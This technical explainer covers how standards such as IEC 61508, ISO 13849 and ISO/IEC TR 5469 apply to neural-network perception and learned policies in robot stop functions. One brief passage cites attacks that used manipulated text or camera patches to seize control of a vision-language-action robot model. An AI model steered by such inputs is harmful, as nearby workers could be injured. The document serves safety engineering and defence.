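# Certifying machine-learned components in robot safety functions

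## What does it mean to certify a robot's safety function?

A safety function brings a machine to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against a specific hazardous event. An emergency stop button performs a safety function, as does a light curtain that halts a press when a hand breaks its beam. Certifying a safety function means showing, usually to an independent assessor, that it will work when needed, and stating how dependable it is. This work is part of functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protective systems working correctly. Fences and floor markings also protect people, but they belong to other branches of safety engineering.

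Both definitions go back to IEC 61508, the general standard for safety systems built from electrical, electronic and programmable parts, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. Before the 1980s, plants ran their protective logic on electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers distrusted them (Lundteigen, 2026, *Functional Safety*). Software was opaque and hard to verify, its faults could stay hidden for long periods, and a small change could introduce new ones. IEC 61508 grew out of the effort to answer those objections, most of which now apply again to machine learning.

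### A robot that must stop

A wheeled warehouse robot with an arm carries bins along aisles where people also walk, and it must stop before it hits a person. That safety function has three parts. A laser scanner or camera senses that someone is in the way. A controller decides whether the gap has become too short. Then a switching device cuts power to the motors, and the brakes stop the wheels. Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine Safety*, stresses that a safety function includes everything from the sensor to the device that acts. Even with an excellent scanner, the robot won't stop in time if its brakes have worn out.

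The warehouse robot's safe state is standing still with the power off, so most faults that cut the power also make it safe. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, point out that a walking humanoid falls over when it loses power, so its safe state depends on a balancing controller that must keep running. The warehouse robot's arm has a smaller version of this problem, since a raised bin may drop when the motors lose power. Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, a guide from the research institute of the German Social Accident Insurance, give extra mechanical brakes as one remedy for vertical axes.

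### How dependable must it be?

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Machine builders can choose between two more specific standards. IEC 62061 adapts IEC 61508 to machinery and stops at SIL 3. ISO 13849, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), uses performance levels (PL) from a to e, with e the most demanding. ISO 13849 is far more popular. In a survey from 2012 and 2013 that Hauke and colleagues report, 90% of 715 respondents used it.

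The two scales share one yardstick, the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour, or PFH (machinery standards write PFHD). A dangerous failure is one that leaves the safety function unable to do its job. Lundteigen sets the bands side by side:

| Dangerous failures per hour (PFH) | Performance level | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | none |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 |
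| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 |

At the weakest level PL d allows, a robot has one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. A fleet of 1,000 robots working around the clock accumulates 8.76 million hours a year, so its operator should expect eight or nine such failures annually. A failure injures someone only if a person steps into the robot's path before the fault is detected.

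The builder works out the performance level (PL) a safety function needs from the hazard. ISO 13849 provides a decision tree with three questions: whether the injury would be slight or irreversible, whether people are exposed seldom or often, and whether they could get out of the way. A heavy robot can injure people irreversibly and shares its aisles with them all day, so the function that protects them needs PL d if they can usually step aside and PL e if they hardly ever can. The robot's arm needs its own analysis because a level applies to one safety function, not to the whole robot.

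Each higher SIL brings stricter requirements on hardware structure, software, procedures and support tools, as well as a lower PFH limit, because, as Lundteigen observes, a PFH figure gives engineers little guidance on how to write software or which tools to trust. The figure is not enough on its own because safety functions fail in two different ways.

### Failures to calculate and failures to prevent

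Safety engineers use "fault", "error" and "failure" in narrow senses. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) reproduces definitions in which a fault is an abnormal condition, an error is a wrong value or state, and a failure is the loss of the function. For example, a cracked solder joint (fault) may corrupt a distance reading (error), so the robot fails to stop (failure).

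A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time and results from degradation of the hardware, in the IEC wording quoted in Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification*. Nobody can tell when a particular relay will stick, but the failure rate across thousands of identical relays is fairly steady, and engineers can add up the rates of parts that all have to work. Ding and colleagues cite such a sum for a Siemens emergency stop. The button and its wiring contribute about 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, and the safety controller contributes 5 × 10⁻⁹. Together they account for about 6% of the 10⁻⁷ that PL e allows, and the rest is left for the contactors that cut the power.

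A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or manufacture, and only a change to these removes it. All software failures are systematic, because code does not wear out. If a bug makes one robot ignore a person at a certain angle, every robot in the fleet has the same bug and will fail the same way under the same conditions. Hauke and colleagues cite an estimate of about 25 errors per 1,000 lines in ordinary software, and two or three in well-written code. Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Concepts and Requirements* that the failure rates attached to each SIL relate to random hardware failures. A PFH of 10⁻⁷ therefore covers hardware failures, such as those caused by ageing contacts and transistors, but not software bugs.

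The classic defences against random failures are redundancy and self-testing, which ISO 13849 sorts into five categories. Categories B and 1 have a single channel, a chain of sensor, logic and output, so one fault can disable the function. Category 1 differs from B only in using parts and principles with a proven record. Category 2 adds automatic tests, normally at least 100 times as often as the function is needed, though a fault can still do harm between tests. Category 3 must survive any single fault, which in practice nearly always requires two channels that check each other. Category 4 must also tolerate an accumulation of undetected faults. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the tests detect, and category 4 requires at least 99%. The structure limits the performance level (PL) a function can reach, however good its parts are. Hauke and colleagues give the maximum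 as PL b for category B, PL c for category 1 and PL d for category 2. Only categories 3 and 4 can reach PL e.

Two channels help only as long as they do not fail together. A common-cause failure is one event that disables both, such as a voltage surge, or dust that coats two scanners at once. Engineers describe the danger with a factor β, the share of a channel's dangerous failures that strike its twin as well. For a pair of identical channels, each with an undetected dangerous failure rate λ and an inspection every T hours, Lundteigen gives

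PFH = ((1 − β)λ)²T + βλ

The first term is the chance that both channels fail independently between inspections, and the second is the contribution from shared causes. Let λ be 10⁻⁶ per hour and T one year. With no shared causes, the pair's failure rate is about 9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. A β of 2% raises this to 2.8 × 10⁻⁸, which is still PL e, and shared causes already contribute most of it. A β of 10% gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, which lowers the pair to PL d. ISO 13849 addresses shared causes with a checklist of countermeasures, including physical separation of the channels and diversity in their technology. A design in category 2, 3 or 4 needs 65 of 100 points, which Hauke and colleagues equate with a β of 2%.

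Engineers address systematic failures differently, by following an orderly process that they draw as a V. The process begins with hazard analysis, which yields a list of safety functions and the level each one needs. The team works down the left side of the V, turning this list into a written specification, then a system design, then a design for each module, and finally code at the bottom. It then works up the right side, testing each module against its design, testing the integrated system against the system design, and validating the finished function against the specification. At each step, someone also verifies that the new result agrees with the previous one. IEC 61508 places this process within a 16-phase life cycle that continues through operation to decommissioning. If the team modifies the system, it returns to whichever earlier phase the change affects.

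All of this depends on the specification. The one Ding and colleagues wrote for their humanoid's work cell requires the robot to come to a balanced standstill when someone crosses the light curtain or presses the emergency stop, and to stay still until an operator resets it. Each of these requirements can be tested. The V-model works well for functions like these, which people can describe in advance.

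### Who assesses, and what a certificate attests

In the European Union, the builder of a machine is responsible for assessing its risks, compiling the technical file, signing a declaration of conformity and attaching the CE mark. The builder may bring in an outside assessor. A new Machinery Regulation will replace the current directive on 20 January 2027. According to Lundteigen, its new rules cover autonomous machines and artificial intelligence, among other subjects.

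Components are usually certified differently. Makers of safety scanners and controllers sell to many industries, and they typically have an outside company, such as exida or one of the German TÜV firms, certify the product to IEC 61508. The standard also requires a functional safety assessment by someone independent of the work. On the scale in Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, the required independence rises with the SIL, from an independent person to an independent department to an independent organisation.

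A certificate states only that a named item meets a named standard, up to a stated level and under stated conditions of use. Hauke and colleagues warn that a manufacturer's PL and PFH figures hold only if the user observes those conditions, which may include adding external diagnostics. Fitting a certified scanner to the warehouse robot therefore does not certify the robot's safety function. The builder still has to show that the scanner, controller and brakes together reach PL d, and that the robot stops within the distance at which the scanner detects a person.

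A safety argument cannot include a protective behaviour merely because it works. The humanoid that Ding and colleagues tested also halts when its own laser sensor detects an obstacle, but they left this behaviour out of the safety argument because nobody had established its performance level, its diagnostic coverage or its independence from the rest of the robot.

It can be hard to decide which standard to name. Standards for a particular type of machine override the general ones, and the standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. But *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) lists applications with mobile platforms among the exclusions in part 1 of the standard's 2025 edition. Driverless trucks have a separate standard, ISO 3691-4, and a robot with both wheels and an arm has features of both types of machine.

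### Where learned components come in

A learned component is software whose behaviour is set mainly by parameters trained on data. The most familiar kind is learned perception, such as a neural network that finds people in camera images. To train one, developers collect many images and mark the people in them. The network starts with arbitrary parameters, so its first predictions are poor. A training program measures the error of each prediction, calculates which way to change each parameter to reduce that error, changes them all slightly, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Developers don't write rules describing what a person looks like. A learned policy chooses the robot's actions, such as how to reach for a bin. Its training data may be recordings of human operators, or the robot's own trial and error, often in simulation, with a score for success.

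The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an unchanged copy of ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and safety functions. According to the report, developing a machine-learned component relies less on a specification and more on observed data. If the data leave out an important case, the model will be wrong in that case, and frequent cases can outweigh rare but real ones. In a warehouse, the rare case might be a worker crouching behind a pallet.

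The report distinguishes three ways to use AI. It can be part of the safety function, as when a network that detects people triggers the stop. It can control the equipment while a conventional safety function guards it. For example, a learned policy steers the robot and moves the arm, and a certified scanner stops both regardless of the policy's output. Or developers can use AI as a tool, for example to generate code or test cases for a safety function that contains no AI when it runs. The consequences of a mistake differ considerably among these uses, which the report grades by what it calls usage levels.

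Developers have no finished checklist for a learned component in a safety function, so they usually make an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim might be that the robot will stop before it hits a person in a particular warehouse at up to 1.5 metres per second. That claim depends on narrower claims about detecting people, reaction time and braking distance, which are supported by evidence such as test records, failure-rate calculations and component certificates. An assessor then looks for weaknesses, such as a hazard that nobody listed, a test that does not resemble the real aisles, or a claim without support.

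## Why do learned components clash with traceability and determinism?

Engineers expect conventional safety software to be traceable and deterministic. Traceability lets an assessor check a safety argument by following links from every requirement to its design, code and test, and from every piece of code back to a requirement. Determinism means that the same input always gives the same output, so a test passed today would also pass tomorrow. A learned component usually lacks traceability. It may well be deterministic, but determinism is less useful in a neural network than in ordinary code.

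### Following one requirement

Suppose the specification for the warehouse robot reads "stop for any person within the protective zone", where the zone is the area ahead that the robot needs for braking. If the robot has a laser scanner, engineers replace "person" with something a program can measure. For example, they might require the controller to cut motor power when three neighbouring beams return a distance inside the zone in two successive scans. A programmer implements this as a loop over the beams, with a comparison and a counter. A tester then places a leg-sized cylinder just inside the edge of the zone, then just outside it. If the robot fails the test, someone can find the faulty line of code.

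If a network that finds people in camera images does the same job, somebody still has to decide what "person" covers. ISO/IEC TR 5469 mentions a pedestrian in a wheelchair as a case that is easy to leave out, because nobody can list every form a pedestrian may take. The labelled training images and the loss function, the formula that scores the network's errors during training, take the place of a specification. A requirement to detect people in wheelchairs then exists only as pictures of them in the training data, and there may be none.

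The link from design to code is weaker still. The program that runs the network multiplies pixel values by parameters and adds up the results, layer after layer. It would be the same program if the developers had trained the network to find forklifts. The parameters, often millions of them, are what distinguish people from pallets, and nobody can identify which ones detect crouching workers. So when the detector misses a crouching worker in a test, the developers have no line of code to correct. They add pictures of crouching workers, retrain the network and test again.

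Retraining creates another difficulty, which TR 5469 calls the non-separability of particular behaviours. In conventional software, a team gives each hazard its own countermeasure and designs the countermeasures not to interfere with each other, so it can verify each one separately. In a network, the countermeasures all share the same parameters. Retraining on the new pictures of crouching workers changes parameters that the network also uses to recognise people carrying boxes, and it may get worse at finding them. After a fix for one hazard, the earlier test results for all the others may therefore no longer hold.

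Developers can restore part of the traceability chain by linking hazards to data. TR 5469 suggests checking that every hazardous scenario has matching data, that the test data include enough examples of its reasonable variations, and that results stay stable across images a human would group together. An assessor could then trace "crouching worker" from the hazard analysis to a labelled set of images and then to a detection rate. This is useful, but it doesn't show how the network produces its detections. Even a well-designed data set doesn't guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour.

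Engineers can also give the network a narrower job. TR 5469 describes a warehouse robot whose network only estimates the distance to whatever each camera pixel shows. Ordinary code turns these distances into a three-dimensional view and triggers a stop if anything violates the safety limits. This design needs no definition of a person, and engineers can state a tolerance for the distances, as they would for a scanner. But whether the network stays within that tolerance still depends on its training data, for example when a person in black trousers stands in front of a black conveyor.

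### Why covering the code is not enough

Testers of safety software measure how much of the program their tests exercise. Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests execute. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that they exercise, counting the "yes" and "no" of a condition separately. IEC 61508 lists 100% of each among its techniques, along with a stricter measure called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. These measures are useful because the structure of conventional code roughly follows the structure of the problem. If no test enters the branch for a dirty scanner window, nobody has tested what the robot does when the window is dirty.

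Network code has no such branches. A typical neuron, the basic unit of a network, calculates

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x values are its inputs and the w values and b are trained parameters. The program repeats this for every neuron, whatever the image shows. One photograph of an empty aisle executes practically every statement. Some of the sums come out positive and others negative, so it exercises both outcomes of the maximum as well. The tester has reached full coverage without showing the detector a single person, and an untrained network with random parameters would score just as high. Coverage remains worthwhile for the software libraries and the ordinary code around the model, where it can expose untested error handling.

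Researchers looked for a substitute inside the network. The testing tool DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage in 2017 (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, 2026). Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. The idea was that a neuron that has never been active resembles a line of code that has never run. But high coverage is very easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100%, and reports that errors in unusual cases still turned up after that.

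Finer coverage measures have not clearly done better. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of many test sets with the number of faults each set revealed, and concluded that coverage was a poor indicator. An MC/DC-style measure for networks did badly in a small experiment in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020). Across 200 test sets of 1,000 inputs, coverage had a correlation of −0.54 with the share of adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered to fool the network, so sets with more of them tended to score lower. The experiment covered one network and one method of attack, so the negative correlation may not generalise, but it does not support the measure. According to *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), earlier high-coverage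 testing probably found faults because the tools were searching for adversarial inputs, and the coverage itself contributed little.

Kim and colleagues examined a leading successor, neural coverage, which measures how much neurons' outputs vary, individually and together. They object that the score can fall when a tester adds tests. Two tests that give a neuron the values +10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding two more with +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the first two tests are still included. To prevent such drops, the inventors count a test only if it raises the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. The same four tests give 62.5 in one order and 100 in another. When Kim and colleagues shuffled standard image sets, the score differed by up to 10.42% between runs. The score also has no upper limit, so a tester can't use it to decide when to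 stop.

Most of this work concerns image classifiers. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested coverage measures on transformer language models, which share their architecture with many newer robot models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise, so the measures mostly reflected whether an input was new. They were better at measuring variety, and tracked the spread of the test data in 26 of 33 configurations. A developer could reasonably use them to find test sets with too little variety, but an assessor has no good reason to accept them in place of branch coverage.

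### Same input and similar input

Most detectors are deterministic, although people often call neural networks unpredictable and mean that they behave randomly. Once training ends, the network is a fixed function f, and the same image x gives the same result f(x), apart from small numerical variations that some processors introduce. A deterministic network can still be unpredictable, because predictability requires f(x′) to be nearly the same as f(x) when x′ is nearly the same as x.

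A toy detector shows how tiny changes to an image can add up to a missed person. It multiplies each of 100,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001, adds up the products, and reports a person if the total exceeds 50. A picture of a worker scores 80. If every pixel shifts by one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, down where its weight is positive and up where it is negative, each shift lowers the total by only 0.001, but together they lower it by 100, to −20. The detector no longer reports the worker, although a human would see no change in the picture. If each pixel shifts up or down at random instead, the shifts mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by about 0.3.

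Real networks have nonlinear steps between many such sums, but tiny changes can add up in them too. TR 5469 describes perturbations, usually imperceptible to people, that attackers find through optimisation, while the same models generally tolerate ordinary noise. This is partly reassuring for a warehouse without attackers, but the report adds that sensor noise or a hardware fault may also shift the output noticeably. Perturbations that fool one network often fool others with different architectures, so two redundant detectors that look independent may miss the same person in the same frame, which is a common-cause failure.

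Ordinary code also has abrupt changes. If the zone ends at 1.5 metres, the scanner program stops the robot for an object at 1.49 metres and ignores it at 1.51. But the engineers chose this boundary, so they know where to test. No engineer chose a detector's boundary between "person" and "no person", which runs through a space with as many dimensions as the image has pixel values. Testing 10,000 images shows what the detector does at 10,000 points in that space, and the tester has to make assumptions about the points in between.

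The output of a deterministic model can seem probabilistic, according to TR 5469. The uncertainty comes from the robot's surroundings, where the network keeps encountering images that nobody has tested. Engineers can respond by estimating how often the detector fails. They are then treating a systematic failure statistically, and the estimate depends on the sample size.

### Does freezing the network settle the matter?

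A sceptic could argue that the clash is overstated. After training, the parameters are fixed numbers in a file. Developers can put the file under version control, verify that each robot runs the approved copy, and repeat every test on it. Safety software has always contained data, such as tables of braking distances, and assessors have been able to evaluate it. Conventional software also has errors and gaps in its specification.

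Freezing a network's parameters prevents the robot from changing its behaviour while it works and ties each test result to an identifiable version. After an accident, investigators can feed the recorded images to the same network and reproduce the decision. According to TR 5469, many of the techniques in IEC 61508 can be applied to AI, including configuration management, performance testing and black-box testing, in which the tester looks only at inputs and outputs.

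A single network parameter differs from an entry in a table of braking distances, though, because it has no meaning that an engineer can check in the same way. A table entry might give the distance the robot needs to stop at 1.2 metres per second with a full load. An engineer can check that distance against a measurement and see whether the values between two entries are plausible. The assessor can use version control to identify exactly which network the developers tested, but not to judge whether they tested it enough.

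Developers would also like to validate a general network once and reuse it. In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) argue that the earlier validation no longer applies once the network is fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular task, because fine-tuning changes its parameters and therefore its behaviour. Freezing the weights therefore addresses the concern about determinism for one version at a time, but not the concerns about traceability and predictability.

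### What explanation methods can restore

Methods that explain a network's decisions might help, since nobody can read its parameters. A common one produces a heat map, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced the result. In one version, which needs no access to the network's internals, a program repeatedly hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes. If the score for "person" drops sharply whenever the program hides a reflective vest, the detector may have learned to find vests. The developers then know to test it on visitors without vests.

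Explanations can reveal a hazard that the test set missed, and they help investigators after an accident. Occasionally a developer can extract a rule from the model and write it as ordinary code, which restores traceability for that rule. TR 5469 allows that if people could fully explain a model's behaviour, they could treat the model much like conventional software.

Current explanation methods cannot replace the missing link between requirement and code. An explanation may be clear and coherent but still inaccurate or incomplete. Understanding a network's middle layers is not enough to justify its safety, because an unexplained process in another layer can overturn the conclusion. A heat map covers only one image, so it may show that the detector responded to a worker's legs in that image, but not that it will do so for the next worker. Even models considered readable, such as decision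 trees, soon grow too complex to follow in real applications. An assessor can still accept explanations as supporting evidence, especially when they expose a fault.

### Policies that sample their actions

Some learned policies are also nondeterministic. Some calculate a probability for each possible action and draw one at random. Others, such as diffusion policies, start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a motion. The same camera image can therefore make the robot reach left one time and right another. If a policy picks a dangerous motion in 1% of draws, a single test has a 99% chance of missing it.

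Developers can make such a policy repeatable by always taking the most probable action, or by fixing and recording the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws. This helps with debugging and accident investigation, but it doesn't make the policy more predictable. A slightly different image may still lead to a very different motion. Errors can also build up because each movement changes what the camera sees next, so two runs that begin almost identically may end very differently.

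Vision-language-action models (VLAs) turn camera images and an instruction in everyday language into commands for the robot's joints. Many do this by converting words, images and movements into a common format of small units called tokens. The wording of the instruction has to be tested too. "Put the bin on the lower shelf" and "the bin goes on the shelf below" should lead to the same motion, but a tester cannot try every phrasing. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) cites work in which attackers used manipulated text or disruptive patches in the camera's view to degrade a VLA's performance or take complete control of its actions. A requirement such as "never swing a bin over a person" also cannot be traced to particular parameters in a VLA, just as "person" could not be traced to particular parameters in the detector.

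Kube and colleagues, from Siemens and the University of Wuppertal, also assessed how ready such models are for industry. They covered 324 robotic foundation models, which are broadly trained and adapt to new tasks or robots with little extra engineering. VLAs are a prominent kind. The researchers derived 149 criteria in 11 groups from the literature on industrial robots, including adaptability, real-time performance, and safety and compliance. They used the language model GPT-5.1 to judge each model's paper against one criterion at a time, 48,276 judgements in all, and instructed it to answer "not fulfilled" unless the paper clearly supported the claim.

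The best model, Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 18 of the 149 criteria, a score of 0.12. Models scored lowest on safety and compliance. That category also has 18 criteria, including a confidence score for the safety of each predicted action and safety rules that stay in force after retraining. Only 11 models (3.4%) met any of them, and Sirius-Fleet met the most, with four. About 81% of the papers contained something relevant to real-time safety reactions, but only one model met that criterion.

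The researchers checked the method by having an expert grade three of the models. The expert and GPT-5.1 agreed on 96.6% of the judgements, but GPT-5.1 missed 22.6% of the criteria that the expert considered fulfilled, so Kube and colleagues treat the scores as a cautious lower bound. The scores are also based on papers rather than on robots at work. A research team that never set out to certify anything would be unlikely to document compliance with safety standards, and some criteria concern the equipment around the model, which an integrator could add. The low scores therefore don't prove that these models move dangerously, but a builder who wanted to use one in a safety function would find almost none of the necessary evidence in the published work.

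## How do IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 treat machine-learned software?

Neither standard bans neural networks from safety functions or explains how to certify one. IEC 61508 has one table row on artificial intelligence, and engineers disagree about what that row covers. ISO 13849 has only general rules for software, most of which assume that a person wrote the program.

### How the technique tables work

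Part 3 of IEC 61508 contains the standard's software rules, and the current edition dates from 2010. According to the abstract of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), these rules apply to any software that forms part of a safety-related system or is used to develop one. A trained network in a robot's stop function therefore falls under part 3, although the rules predate the boom in deep learning.

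Part 3 sets no failure rate for code, because software failures are systematic. Instead, it has tables of techniques for preventing mistakes or limiting their effects, with a grade for each technique at each SIL. IEC (1997), a draft of the first edition, defines four grades:

| Grade | Meaning | Duty of the development team |
|---|---|---|
| HR | highly recommended | give reasons for omitting the technique and agree them with the assessor |
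| R | recommended, less strongly | none stated |
| --- | no recommendation for or against | none stated |
| NR | positively not recommended | give reasons for using the technique and agree them with the assessor |

The recommendations usually get stronger as the SIL rises. In the draft, formal methods, which describe software mathematically, have no recommendation at SIL 1, but are recommended (R) at SIL 2 and 3 and highly recommended (HR) at SIL 4. Strongly typed languages, whose compilers reject many errors that mix up types of data, are highly recommended at every level. Where techniques are alternatives, the team needs only one of them. A team can't reach a SIL just by using the listed techniques. Under the draft, the assessor should also consider whether the chosen methods suit the problem and whether the developers understand them.

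Analog Devices' *Can AI Code Be Safe?* lists 16 properties that safety software should have under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, including completeness, predictability, freedom from ambiguity and the ability to be safely modified. These should emerge from the whole development process rather than be built in one by one, and an annex to the standard shows which techniques contribute to each property. A developer who cannot use a listed technique can therefore try to show that another method produces the same property.

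### The row on artificial intelligence

The fifth row of the software architecture table in IEC 61508-3 (Table A.2) is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The technique has no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and is not recommended (NR) at SIL 2, 3 and 4. These grades appear in the 1997 draft, and Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* gives the same ones for the 2010 edition. The warehouse robot's stop function is PL d, which corresponds to SIL 2, so the technique is not recommended for it.

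Many engineers take the row to cover AI in general. Analog Devices does too, and names complexity as one of the main objections. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) links the NR grade to properties that AI may compromise, such as predictability, simplicity and a testable design. It also describes IEC 61508 as practically forbidding AI in many critical infrastructures. That is too strong even if the row does cover all AI, because a team may use an NR technique if the assessor accepts the team's reasons for using it.

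The words "fault correction" suggest a narrower reading, and the description in part 7 of the standard (clause C.3.9 in the 2010 edition, C.3.12 in the first) supports it. In the first edition (IEC, 2000), the aim is to react flexibly to possible hazards while the system is running. The AI would predict faults from trends, correct them and support maintenance. Developers might derive its rules directly from the specification and check them against it. This describes an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules, rather than a neural network, whose parameters are not derived from a specification. One of the two works the clause cites is a 1989 textbook on expert systems.

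The entry also refers to a warning about error-correcting codes, which says that a safety system should normally discard faulty data rather than try to repair it. For example, if dust covers part of the robot's scanner window and a program fills in the missing distances from earlier scans, the robot keeps driving, partly on guesses, when it could have stopped. The committee seems to have been wary of this kind of repair. The next row, dynamic reconfiguration, has the same grades and concerns software that moves to the remaining hardware after a failure.

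Another entry, for the "safety bag", suggests that the committee did not object to AI as such. A safety bag is an independent computer that monitors the main one and keeps its actions safe. The 1997 draft recommends it from SIL 2 upwards, and the only work that part 7 cites for it is a conference paper, *Using AI Techniques to Improve Software Safety*.

Braband (Siemens Mobility) and Schäbe (the certifier TÜV Rheinland) argue for the narrower reading in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They consider AI that performs the control function itself to be a feature of the system rather than a reaction to its faults, so a network that detects people would fall outside the row. This reading fits the wording better than the broad one.

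A comparison with railways strengthens the case. NEK's *Railway Applications* (2023) is the Norwegian edition of EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, which replaced EN 50128. Its table of architecture techniques has a row called "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", so it clearly covers neural networks. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces a draft amendment of April 2026 that lists familiar difficulties with trained models, including weak traceability and unclear test coverage. The draft also clarifies that the table applies to software that runs in operation, and not directly to AI tools that help engineers write code. The row in IEC 61508 comes with no comparable discussion of training data or trained models.

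### What the narrower reading leaves unsolved

Even if the AI row does not apply, the network must still satisfy the rest of part 3, which requires predictable behaviour. Braband and Schäbe propose accepting statistically predictable behaviour. An assessor would examine the model and its training data, estimate how often the model errs, and count those errors toward the safety function's limit on dangerous failures.

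For the warehouse robot, PL d allows fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Suppose the camera, controller and brakes use half of this, and people step into the robot's path ten times an hour. The network may then miss a person at most once in 20 million encounters:

5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 10 encounters per hour = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per encounter

The proposal changes the standard more than it interprets it, because the standard's failure-rate targets apply only to random hardware failures. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the German ExamAI project, describes the technique tables as insufficient for AI because methods for avoiding, removing and tolerating faults differ so much between neural networks and ordinary code. A builder who offers an error rate in place of the techniques therefore has to persuade the assessor that the substitution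 is legitimate and that the rate is low enough.

### How TR 5469 reads the tables

Annex A of TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces in full, goes through the tables of IEC 61508-3 row by row and comments on each technique's use for AI. It says only that the requirement in the AI row is under review for future editions.

The annex separates use-case-independent elements from use-case-dependent ones. A use-case-independent element, such as a library that multiplies matrices on a graphics processor, does the same job whatever the network is for. Engineers can specify the correct matrix product and the permitted rounding error, review the code and test it like any other software. The use-case-dependent element is the trained model. The table below shows how the comments differ, with the SIL 2 grades from the 1997 draft.

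| Technique | Grade at SIL 2 | Libraries and similar code | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional and black-box testing | HR | applicable | applicable |
| Configuration management | HR | applicable | applicable |
| Error-detecting codes | R | applicable | applicable |
| Coding standard | HR | applicable | very difficult |
| Strongly typed language | HR | applicable | very difficult |
| Static analysis (examining code without running it) | HR | applicable | more difficult |
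| Formal proof | R | possible for portions | hardly possible for the whole application |
| Stateless design | not listed | not appropriate | not appropriate |

Techniques that treat the software as a black box or protect a file from corruption work well for machine-learned software. For instance, an error-detecting code can reveal that a memory fault has altered one of the network's parameters, even if nobody knows what the parameter means. Techniques that depend on people reading the program apply to the matrix library, but an assessor learns little about the model from them, because a developer can write the library in a restricted subset of C++ and still train the network on badly labelled images.

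Many entries in Annex A state only that a technique is applicable, not how to apply it. One example is boundary value analysis, in which testers choose inputs on either side of a limit. They can do this for the edge of the robot's protective zone, but not for the network's boundary between "person" and "no person". An assessor who accepted boundary tests for the detector would need to be clear about which boundary the tests covered.

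A stateless program keeps nothing in memory from one cycle to the next, which makes it easier to test. Annex A calls stateless design inappropriate for AI and gives no reason. This is puzzling, because a detector that processes each camera image separately could meet the requirement. The objection makes more sense for a network that follows a person across several images.

The annex suggests substitutes for some techniques. IEC 61508 limits the size of software modules so that people can understand them. Since a very short program can run an enormous network, TR 5469 suggests limiting the number of nodes, connections or layers instead. It gives no figure, and a network small enough for anyone to understand would probably be too small to recognise people reliably. For graceful degradation, which means dropping less critical functions after a failure, the annex suggests reacting when the network's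 confidence in its output falls. For example, the robot might slow down when its detector has low confidence about whether a dark shape is a person. This helps only if confidence falls when the network is about to make a mistake.

Annex A covers only Class I elements, which TR 5469 defines as AI elements that can meet existing safety standards. A developer cannot cite it to show that a deep network belongs in that class.

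### What the machinery standards require

ISO 13849-1 has its own software rules, so most machine builders never have to work through IEC 61508-3. The 2023 edition, which CEN's *Safety of machinery* (2023) adopts as a European standard, covers the design of software for safety functions regardless of the type of technology and energy. Its examples are electrical, hydraulic, pneumatic and mechanical systems, so this wording does not establish how the standard applies to machine learning.

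The rules distinguish embedded software from application software. A component's manufacturer supplies its embedded software, such as the program in a laser scanner. The machine builder writes the application software, such as the logic that stops the motors when the scanner detects someone. The rules also distinguish two kinds of programming language. With a limited variability language, the builder connects ready-made function blocks, often in a graphical editor, and has few opportunities to make an obscure mistake. A full variability language such as C++ can express almost any program.

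ISO 13849-1 covers application software written in a limited variability language up to PL e. Application software in a full variability language must follow the standard's rules for embedded software. For PL a to d, the standard itself lists the necessary measures, which include documentation, modular design and functional testing. From PL c, they also include configuration management, coding standards and code review. At PL e, the developer has to follow IEC 61508-3 for SIL 3, unless two channels run software that differs in specification, design and coding.

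IEC 62061 refers developers to IEC 61508 for a different reason. The Slovenian edition (SIST, 2021) leaves the design of complex programmable subsystems, including systems on chip and microcontroller boards, to IEC 61508. The computer that runs the robot's detector would almost certainly be such a subsystem, whatever the SIL.

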